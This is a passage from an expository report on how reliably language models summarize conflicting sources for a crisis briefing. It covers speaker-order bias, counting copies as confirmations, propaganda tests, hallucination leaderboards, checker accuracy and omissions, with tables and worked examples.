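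They needed this indirect method because ordinary scores barely change when a summary attributes a view to the wrong person. In their toy debate, John wants to spend more on doughnuts and Paul calls it a waste of money. Swapping the two men's opinions lowers the summary's BERTScore from 0.79 to 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase lowers it to 0.62. Scoring speaker by speaker ranks the swapped version slightly below the paraphrase, at 0.50 compared with 0.56.

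Speaking order had the largest effect on how accurately a summary represented someone, consistent with the earlier evidence on position bias. With order accounted for, the Claude models represented speeches in languages other than English less accurately. They also gave fuller accounts of speeches by left-of-centre parties, and the difference came mainly from omitting more of what other parties said rather than misreporting it. Cunningham and colleagues did not control for differences in what the parties' speeches contained, so the evidence for a political preference is suggestive at best.

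The language result could matter more in a crisis abroad, where the people closest to events may write in a language that few others use. The gap persisted when the models received official English translations, but some of it may have other causes, because those translations can lose information and the similarity score is less reliable for languages with little online text.

Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly reduce the order effect. GPT-5's summaries were less accurate with this instruction.

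### Separating the merging from the writing

If instructing a model to be fair doesn't work, the alternative is to record each source's position before writing the summary. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own "speaker", a separate model call that is given passages from that document only. A "moderator" call receives short extracts from all the documents, picks the speakers relevant to each topic and writes a question for each one. The speakers reply with facts for and against, which go into an outline with the document's number. A final step turns the outline into a summary with citations.

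They tested this on debatable questions, such as whether law school is worth it, with about ten web documents per question. On one of their two question sets, three-paragraph summaries cited these shares of the documents, in percent:

| Method | Whole summary | Average paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker per document | 87 | 61 |
| Summarize each document, then merge | 79 | 36 |
| All documents in one prompt | 59 | 28 |

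On the same questions, people rated the speaker-based summaries as more balanced than those from a single prompt (4.03 against 3.55 out of 5) and about equally readable. Most of the improvement seems to come from the separate calls. On the other question set, when the researchers instead put extracts from all the documents in one prompt, the share of documents represented in the outline fell from 79 to 47 percent.

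All these comparisons used a GPT-4 preview from 2023, so the gap may be smaller for current models. A summary can also cite a document without conveying its main point. One of the paper's scores is higher when a summary cites equal numbers of "yes" and "no" documents, which suits a question about law school but not every question in a crisis. A briefing that gave an anonymous post as much space as six laboratory measurements would show that the sources disagree, but it would wrongly make the two sides look equally well supported.

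Padmakumar and colleagues instead break every article into key points and choose a varied subset with a determinantal point process, a statistical model in which the chance of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix of similarities between its items. For two points with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². It is 1 for two unrelated points but about 0.1 for two near copies with a similarity of 0.95, so the method rarely selects both copies. Coverage of the DiverseSumm answers rose from 48 to 59 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet, but only from 55 to 58 percent for GPT-4o. The method also discards the number of sources supporting each point, which the mayor needs.

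Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, take the merging away from the writing model altogether. In their test on film reviews, a model first records each critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. Software then finds the set of verdicts with the smallest total distance from all the critics' verdicts, and a language model puts the result into prose. The main comparison was Fusion-of-N, which gives the writing model all the reviews and asks it to combine them. A model judge scored how well each summary preserved disagreements between critics, from 1 to 10:

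| Writing model | Model merges the reviews | Software merges the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Merging by software greatly improved the LLaMA summaries but made GPT-5's worse. GPT-5's summaries may have suffered because the merged verdicts left out minority opinions. If the software simply adds up the distances, seven positive reviews and three negative ones merge into "positive", and the model writing the summary gets no information about the three. That can't be the whole explanation, because the LLaMA models wrote from the same merged verdicts and scored higher than GPT-5.

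A mixed verdict on a film's plot is informative, but a compromise between conflicting reports is a problem in a crisis briefing. If one person reports that a leak has stopped and another reports that liquid is still running, a summary somewhere in between matches neither report.

Cunningham and colleagues had more success with a structured version of hierarchical merging. A model fills in a form for each speech, with fields for the issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotes. It then summarizes all the positions together, all the arguments together, and so on, and combines these summaries into one text. This reduced the order effect in all five models, although with GPT-5 and the Claude models, the summaries became a little less accurate for the first speakers and more accurate for those in the middle. The gap between languages mostly remained.

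Of these methods, filling in a form separately for each source has the best support with recent models. Wan and colleagues got worse summaries from merging, but they merged free prose without such a form. Merging by software looks useful mainly for weak models.

### Whether models notice a shared origin

A form that lists five sources can still lead to double counting if nobody groups them. One clinical trial, for example, often produces several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) used such papers to test whether models count trials or publications. One case started with evidence from a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, then added two more papers, a later analysis of the same trial and a report of a separate trial.

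When asked which paper was independent, GPT-5.5 answered correctly ten times out of ten for this treatment and for each of two others. In separate sessions, the researchers added the later analysis to the evidence and asked for an overall judgment. GPT-5.5 then marked the analysis as independent corroboration five times out of five for each treatment, even though it could identify the shared origin when asked directly. It did treat exact repeats as duplicates.

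GPT-5.5 stopped making this error when it was instructed to combine evidence by trial and given labels showing which trial each paper came from. In two further cases, the error fell from four runs in five to none, and the model still credited the separate trial. The same change had no effect on two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. The tests covered only five medical topics, which is a small sample, and repeating runs on one topic doesn't make it larger.

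News copies are a closer match to the cable. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9 percent of them to a near copy from another outlet. Wire stories and articles shared within one media group were the most common kinds. They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. The percentages of false claims that the models accepted were:

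| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical copies | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64 to 76 could be chance, so exact copies may have had little effect on its answers. When three reports made the same claim in different words, the model adopted that claim every time. This is worrying because newsrooms often reword news agency stories.

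With the note about a single source, Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every true claim about invented people, so the note is not the complete fix it appears to be for that model. The model accepted fewer claims than it did when given only one report, so it was treating the note as a warning instead of counting three reports as one. In a briefing, the same reaction could cause a model to leave out an accurate cable.

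Attributing the reports to reputable outlets (Reuters, AP and BBC News) did not make any of the four models more likely to accept them. Metales and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which models did prefer institutional sources, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a message's claimed origin can change how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing authenticates that origin. None of these results suggests that a model will reliably weigh sources by quality without help.

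Shao and colleagues are also cautious about the usual remedy, which is to instruct the model to count each source once. This instruction would help little if the model already discounts repetition. Their preregistered test of grouping detected no difference.

The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.5. The experiments all asked models to judge claims or combine evidence, and none measured whether a written summary presented copies of the same source as independent confirmation.

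### When the origin is false

Grouping the copies doesn't help if the original is a lie, since even a faithful summary of a planted story misleads its reader.

The public broadcaster NPR tested current chatbots on such stories with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and compared the answers with results from four search engines.

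About three in four of the chatbots' answers debunked the falsehood. Only 12 of 180, or 7 percent, left it entirely unchallenged, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. For ordinary search results, the figure was 18 of 120 first pages, or 15 percent. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's mostly debunked the falsehoods, and Bing's mostly didn't. (Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links.)

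A briefing needs to trace claims to their origin, and some answers did. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. When NewsGuard asked about the same petition in its own tests, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and Microsoft's Copilot cited one of a network of 13 fake news sites. A reader could easily mistake these two citations for independent confirmations.

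Naming a source doesn't always protect the reader either. Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI warned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which a reader might not reach.

A list of trusted outlets also cannot replace tracing each claim to its origin. NewsGuard describes a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but *The Telegraph* and News.com.au had already spread the story, and chatbots then repeated it as fact. NewsGuard rates both outlets as reliable.

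The choice of model matters too. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

The NPR test results are encouraging but probably overstate how well a model would do in a crisis, because the chatbots could search the web and NewsGuard had already investigated every narrative. Abu-Fadel describes separate research in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of the rest. There may be no fact-checks in the first hours of a leak, and a model summarizing a fixed set of 32 reports can't find a rebuttal outside that set.

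### Keeping the origin, the count and the dissent

The results for GPT-5.5 suggest using a separate step to trace where claims came from. The model would list where each report got each claim, a person would check the list, and the model would then write the summary from the claims grouped by origin. Krishna and colleagues supplied the correct groups themselves, so it is unclear whether a model's own list would work as well.

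The list should be organized by claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* points out that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and have independent evidence for another. The city bulletin may copy the cable's account of the leak but also contain the city's own count of households without water, which would be lost if the bulletin were discarded as a duplicate.

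For the five reports, the grouped claims would look like this:

| Origin | Position on the leak | Reports that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment office's cable, 06:00 | Stopped | 3 |
| Drone team, 07:00 | No discharge from the main outfall | 1 |
| Fire crew, 09:00 | Still running from a side pipe | 1 |

The prompt should then tell the model to keep each position that could affect the decision, name its origin, and never describe repetition as confirmation. Merely warning it that three reports share a source could make it drop the cable's claim, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's reaction shows. The resulting passage might read:

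> Sources disagree on whether the leak has stopped. The regional environment office said in a 06:00 cable that it had, and three reports repeat the cable without adding evidence. A drone team saw no discharge from the main outfall at 07:00. At 09:00 a fire crew reported liquid still running from a side pipe.

The mayor can now ask whether anyone has checked the side pipe since nine o'clock. But the passage is more than four times as long as the smoothed sentence, so the briefing should include this much detail only for disagreements that could change the decision.

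Finding the shared origin is the hardest step, because reports such as the city bulletin don't cite their sources. In tests by Metales and colleagues, software that compares wording caught 92 percent of lightly edited copies but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded.

They therefore tried comparing names, numbers and quotes instead. If *E*(*o*) is the set of these items in an earlier report and *E*(*r*) the set in a later one, the later report's novelty is

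*N* = (number of items in *E*(*r*) but not in *E*(*o*)) ÷ (number of items in *E*(*r*))

A novelty below 0.4 marks the later report as a likely copy. The test flagged 91 percent of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it flagged just 17 percent of real articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add details. It also can't distinguish agreement from contradiction, since "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same names. Someone should read a flagged report before removing it, in case it is the only one that disagrees. If nobody can establish where a report's claim came from, the briefing should list the origin as unknown and not count the report as a separate confirmation.

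## Checking for claims the sources do not support

A briefing can name the origin of every report and still contain a claim that appears in none of them. For example, "The plant has now shut down" would sound natural beside the reports about the leak, and a mayor who believed it might send the fire crew home. Software can look for unsupported claims by comparing a summary with its sources. Published estimates of how often such claims occur range from about 3 percent to more than 40 percent, largely because researchers count different things, use different texts and set different standards of support.

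### Four labels for a doubtful claim

For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, mark doubtful passages in 660 model-written summaries. Their scheme has four labels, shown here with sentences about the harbour report:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The source states something incompatible | "The filters failed in two homes with high water pressure" |
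| Absent | The source neither states nor implies it, and it isn't known to be true | "The plant has now shut down" |
| Benign | The source doesn't contain it, but common knowledge or logic supports it | "Water pressure is often lower on upper floors" |
| Questionable | Careful readers disagree about whether it is an error | "The team blames the Eastside plant" |

Bao and colleagues call the first two kinds "unwanted". Labeling an addition benign is risky in an emergency. Many people would accept "Residents should boil tap water first" as common sense, but boiling, which kills germs, does not remove many chemical contaminants. The annotator has to know whether an addition is true to tell if it is benign or unwanted, and on the first night of a leak nobody may know. Anyone checking a crisis briefing should therefore treat every addition as unsupported until someone confirms it.

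Even specialists found the labels hard to apply. When they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed the cases. It then reached 0.75 (where 1 is perfect) for summaries that were either clean or clearly wrong, but only 0.58 when questionable cases were included as a third class.

The choice of labels also changes which model looks best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made unwanted claims in 49 percent of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of ten models. With benign and questionable claims included, its rate was 84 percent and it fell to joint seventh. (All the rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose texts whose summaries had divided the checking software.)

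### How a checker works

A typical checker splits the summary into single claims, compares each claim with the sources and keeps the best match. Take the sentence "Filters removed the toxin in 18 of 20 homes, and the Eastside plant, which leaked it, has shut down." A language model first turns this into claims that make sense on their own, replacing "it" with "the toxin". A second model, or the same one with another prompt, then estimates how likely it is that each document supports each claim. With three documents, the invented results might be:

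| Claim | Field report | Owner's press release | Hospital's notice | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters removed the toxin in 18 of 20 homes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| The toxin leaked from the Eastside plant | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| The Eastside plant has shut down | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the checker passes the first two claims and flags the third. The second claim passes even though it omits the field report's "probably", so a simple threshold can miss a lost hedge.

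In symbols, let *M*(*d*, *s*) be 1 if document *d* supports claim *s* and 0 if it doesn't. For *m* claims, the summary's score is

score = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *M*(*d*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

which is 2/3 here. Wan and colleagues compared this rule with taking the lowest or the average match across documents, and the best match agreed most closely with human judgments.

Splitting a text into claims also introduces errors. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared a model's lists of claims with the 100 texts they came from. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the lists left out 273 facts, about one in six. The checker never receives those facts, so it can't check whether the sources support them.

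### One Google product, two very different rates

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. Xu and colleagues' paper is the primary source for the finding that nearly one in nine claims in them lacks support. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches, collected 7,583 overviews and checked 98,020 claims against the pages that each overview cited:

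| Verdict | Share of claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6 | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page confirms |
| Loosely supported | 4.4 | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gives for 2025 |
| Sources conflict | 1.4 | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, but one cited page gives 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7 | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page explains that it only loops around it |
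| Absent | 7.0 | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |

The last three rows make up the 11.0 percent. A stricter checker would also reject loosely supported claims like the one about the Oscars, which would raise the total to 15.4 percent. The 11.0 percent could also be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not collect cited pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every contradicted or absent claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the software read them. The errors were spread unevenly, and 42 percent of the overviews had none.

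Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested the same product in September 2026 with 3,611 health questions and got a much worse result. Their checker, a model called HallOumi, found support for only 47.1 percent of the cited statements it could assess. But it was too strict. On 100 statements that people also judged, the verdicts compared as follows:

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: unsupported |
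|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 |
| People: unsupported | 3 | 30 |

HallOumi therefore passed 76.1 percent of the supported statements and 9.1 percent of the unsupported ones. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, the share that HallOumi passes should be

0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*)

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives *p* = 0.567, the corrected estimate that Agnoli and colleagues report. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 45 to 69 percent, because the correction depends on only 100 statements.

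On that estimate, about 43 percent of the cited statements lacked support, roughly four times Xu and colleagues' rate. The focus on health can't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found only 5 percent of health claims unsupported, their best result for any category. Agnoli and colleagues point to the different checker and to their harder questions, which came from a set of realistic health conversations and had a median length of 31 words. The studies also seem to differ in what counted as support. Xu and colleagues accepted any page that the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages cited for the particular statement, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence would count as support only in Xu and colleagues' study.

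Neither rate applies directly to the harbour briefing, because Google's system finds its own sources. A model that is given 32 reports and told to use nothing else has a simpler task. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's system may write some answers mainly from what the model learned in training and then look for pages to cite. Overviews with no citations did about as well on doctors' criteria as overviews with them, and the share of statements supported by the cited pages did not predict accuracy.

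### Vectara's two leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting unsupported claims, runs a test closer to that job. It instructs each model to summarize a text using only the information in the text. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, scores every summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the percentage of summaries, not claims, that fail.

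The original leaderboard, from 2023, used about 1,000 articles from sources such as news sites and Wikipedia. Their median length was only about 217 words, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to work from.) The best models' results became too similar for the test to separate them.

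The new leaderboard has more than 7,700 texts of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them complex, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Rates of unsupported claims rose sharply. In the launch results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10 percent. Models generally failed more often on longer texts and on complex ones. This is a bad sign for the harbour reports, which together are more than six times as long as the longest text in the test.

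The share of summaries with an unsupported claim also depends on their length. If 1 percent of a model's claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, about 5 percent of its five-claim summaries would contain an error, compared with 14 percent of fifteen-claim summaries and 33 percent of forty-claim summaries. Vectara reports each model's average summary length but doesn't adjust the hallucination rate for it.

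Vectara profits if customers worry about unsupported claims, and it scores its leaderboard with a product it sells. It also keeps the texts private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

Tamber and colleagues, most of whom have worked at Vectara, concede that HHEM and similar checkers make many mistakes. Their alternative, FaithJudge, gives a model judge other summaries of the same text, with human notes on their errors, before the judge scores a new one. In rankings of ten models by their errors, FaithJudge ordered 6 pairs of models differently from the human annotators, compared with 16 pairs for the original leaderboard.

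FaithJudge is the better way to compare models, but it can't check a briefing on new reports because it relies on annotations of nine other summaries of the same reports, which won't exist yet.

### Do reasoning models do worse?

Vectara's launch post draws attention to the high rates of reasoning models. DeepSeek supplies a suggestive pair, since its reasoning model R1 exceeded 10 percent while DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to the top. Tamber and colleagues' results point the other way. The table gives the percentage of responses that FaithJudge counted as hallucinated for six of their twelve models, first across all tasks (summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses) and then for the 222 summaries alone:

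| Model | Reasoning model | All tasks (%) | Summaries only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 7.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| o3-mini-high | Yes | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.9 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 16.4 | 20.3 |

Both reasoning models are among the best three at summarizing. A later list in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) ranks a version of R1, at 9.8 percent, ahead of GPT-4.1, at 11.9 percent. The judge was o3-mini-high, which might have favoured its own responses, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, when used as the judge, also ranked o3-mini-high's responses first, ahead of its own.

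The claim that reasoning models do worse is therefore unproven. Vectara's pattern may be real for long, difficult texts, which FaithJudge's tests mostly lack. It may also reflect longer summaries, or the prompt's instruction "Do not infer", which reasoning models may be more likely to break. Neither leaderboard runs one model on the same texts with reasoning on and off, which would test the claim directly. For a briefing, the risk that reasoning adds unsupported claims has to be weighed against the help it gave DeepSeek-V3.2 with conflicting passages.

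### The broadcasters' study

The best-known high figure, 45 percent, comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main percentages come from the 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Of these answers, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had significant sourcing problems and 20 percent had significant accuracy problems.

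This test had the assistants answer questions from sources they found themselves rather than summarize supplied text, so the 45 percent figure is not an error rate for summaries. "Sourcing problems" included citing nothing or linking to an irrelevant page. Gemini accounts for much of the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent or less for each of the others.

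The EBU looked for change over time only in the BBC's answers, comparing two rounds about six months apart. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent. The comparison is rough, because the first round had 362 answers, mostly from paid versions of the assistants, and the second had 237 from free versions. The journalists were also judging how the assistants had used reporting by the journalists' own employers, and the EBU warns that assistants may be drawing readers away from publishers.

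Any summary that uses quotation marks may misquote its source. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12 percent had significant problems with those quotes. Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and still presented the words as a quote. Altered quotes are the easiest unsupported claims to catch, because an exact text search of the sources won't find them.

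### Models and headache specialists

These rates would mean more beside the error rate of a competent person doing the same work. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, provide a small comparison. Ten specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word summary of the research on one clinical question. Three models answered the same ten questions, using abstracts that software had retrieved from the medical database PubMed. Each specialist then rated the four summaries for five questions that other specialists had answered, without knowing who or what had written them. For correctness and completeness, raters started at 10 and took off a point for each flaw. They scored usefulness directly. The averages were:

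| Writer | Correctness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 6.12 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 6.60 |

Sonnet matched the specialists on correctness and lost the fewest points of any writer for made-up content, 0.3 per rating. It lost none for made-up citations, which implies that about 0.6 of its lost points were for misreading real studies. The specialists lost only 0.18 for misreading, so more of their lost points must have been for material that raters thought had no basis, perhaps because some specialists wrote from clinical experience without a reference.

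Fifty ratings per writer are too few to show that Sonnet and the specialists are equal, and the raters chose the specialist's summary as their favourite in 26 of 50 cases. The model summaries date from early 2025, so newer models may do better. The study gives reason not to assume that a human summary contains no unsupported claims. It also suggests that a real citation is only weak evidence that a claim is supported, since a model can cite the right paper and misreport its findings.

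### How accurate are the checkers?

Ordinary accuracy is a misleading measure here. If 90 percent of claims are supported, a checker that passes everything is right 90 percent of the time but misses every unsupported claim. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of supported claims the checker passes and the percentage of unsupported claims it flags. A checker that passes everything scores 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

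Wan and colleagues assembled eight sets of long documents with summaries that people had already checked. The best checker, GPT-4o with all the documents in its input, averaged 64.1 percent. It scored 57.4 percent on DiverseSumm, the set most like the harbour reports because its news articles give conflicting accounts.

The order of the documents affected the checking of summaries as well as the writing. On the MultiNews set, where the order carries no information, GPT-4o scored 52.2 percent as a checker with the original order and 60.0 percent with the most relevant documents first. Checking each document separately and taking the best match avoids this problem, and it lowered average accuracy by less than one point.

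Later results look better, but the tests differ too much to show a trend:

| Checker | Material | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Wan and colleagues' test | Eight sets of mostly long documents | 64 |
| GPT-4o, in Tamber and colleagues' test | Four other sets, including FaithBench | 77 |
| o3-mini-high without annotated examples | FaithBench only | 69 |
| o3-mini-high with FaithJudge | FaithBench only | 84 |
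| HallOumi, from the counts above | Cited health statements | 84 |

GPT-4o's two scores differ by 13 points, so the texts and the prompt can matter as much as the model. FaithBench is deliberately hard, and the best checker in Bao and colleagues' original test on it scored only 58 percent. The gain from 69 to 84 percent came from human notes, which a new briefing would not have.

Splitting a summary into claims doesn't always improve checking. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, several small specialized checkers did better with separate claims, but GPT-4o did better with whole summaries (77 percent, compared with 73 percent for separate claims). Separate claims are still more useful to an editor, who needs to know which sentence to fix.

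Xu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 95.6 percent, for the model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. This is ordinary accuracy, weighted by how common each verdict was, and it is based on only 100 verdicts. People agreed with all 60 verdicts that a claim lacked support and with 38 of the 40 that it had some. Because supported verdicts are so common, even two mistakes in 40 could matter a lot. If both of those claims were actually unsupported, and the same were true of 5 percent of all supported verdicts, the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15 percent instead of 11, and the checker would have missed more than a quarter of them. A sample of 40 is too small to rule that out.

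Current models can be very good at easier versions of the task. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), models looked for known errors in answers about the author's life, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But one person's biography is short and consistent, and none of these tests has a checker compare a page with 200,000 tokens of reports that contradict one another.

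### Forty claims and one checker

Suppose the harbour briefing contains 40 claims and 4 of them, or 10 percent, lack support. That is close to the rate in Xu and colleagues' study, although the rate for a real briefing could be quite different. Let *h* be the checker's hit rate, the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. Then

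errors that survive = 4 × (1 − *h*)

false alarms = 36 × *f*

Tamber and colleagues' counts supply one pair of rates. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 bad summaries, so *h* is 81 percent, and 27 of 203 good ones, so *f* is 13 percent. These are rates for whole summaries, with the help of human notes, so they may be too optimistic for single claims in a new briefing. The table adds HallOumi's rates and those of a checker with a balanced accuracy of 64 percent that is equally good at passing and flagging:

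| Rates from | *h* (%) | *f* (%) | Errors caught | Errors that survive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithJudge | 81 | 13 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| HallOumi | 91 | 24 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 8.6 |
| A 64 percent checker | 64 | 36 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 13.0 |

With FaithJudge's rates, the checker raises about eight flags, three of which mark real errors. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the four errors is 1 − 0.813⁴, or 56 percent. If the splitting step also loses one fact in six, as it did in Xu and colleagues' study, only 3.3 of the four errors reach the checker on average, and 1.3 of the four go undetected.

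The false alarms are a reason not to let software delete every claim it flags. Deleting all eight claims would remove about five supported ones along with the three errors, and one of the five might be the warning about low water pressure. A person should instead check each flagged claim against the reports, which would take minutes.

Adding more checkers doesn't reliably catch the unsupported claims that one checker misses. On FaithBench, a majority vote of four models scored 80 percent, lower than the best of the four alone, although voting did help on another set of summaries. A better use of time is to identify the few claims that the mayor's decision depends on, such as whether the plant has shut down, and look for the passage that supports each one, even if the checker has passed it.

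## Finding what was left out

A checker that looks in the reports for support for each claim in the harbour briefing could pass all 40 claims without revealing that the briefing never mentions low water pressure. To find an omission, someone has to start from the reports and decide which of the missing facts belonged in the briefing.

### Why an omission is harder to catch

At 20 words a sentence, the 32 reports contain about 8,000 sentences and the 500-word page contains about 25. Software that listed everything missing from the page would therefore reproduce nearly all of the reports.

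The software also has to judge importance, and with this many sentences even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 50 of the sentences are vital and the software wrongly rates 5 percent of the others as vital, it raises about 400 false alarms. A checker for unsupported claims with the same error rate would wrongly flag about two of the briefing's claims.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) counts a source sentence as an omission if it is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and the summary doesn't cover it. Models can make a fair attempt at judging coverage, since this resembles ordinary fact checking in reverse. Salience can't be determined from the text alone, because it depends on the reader.

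### How often it happens

The clearest rates come from medicine, where clinicians can compare a summary with the patient's record. Lin and colleagues call omission the most common failure in such evaluations, citing two studies. In a 2026 study by Kahl and colleagues, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported claims across 147 AI-generated chart summaries. The gap was much narrower in a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues, where 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits contained omissions and 42 percent contained unsupported claims.

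Factual errors are sometimes more common than omissions. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) reports ratings of 120 model-written summaries of video clips. About 36 percent left out something legally relevant, and 45 percent contained a factual error.

The number of omissions found also depends on how hard people look. Kahl and colleagues' figures imply roughly one omission for every three summaries. When Lin and colleagues gave two clinicians a ranked list of possible omissions for each of 25 hospital summaries, both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 per summary, about nine times as many. The two studies used different summaries and standards, and seeing a list of possible omissions may have made the clinicians more likely to confirm them. Still, I expect people who only read a summary beside a long record to miss many omissions, so the lower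 figure is probably an undercount.

### Can a model see a gap?

The obvious shortcut is to give a model the reports and the briefing and ask what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested a much easier version of this. They took poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub, deleted about a tenth of the lines, and gave models both the original and the shortened version. The models had to list the deleted lines. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

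| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

These are poor results for inputs that averaged 5,000 tokens. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would struggle to notice that a briefing lacks one vital fact.

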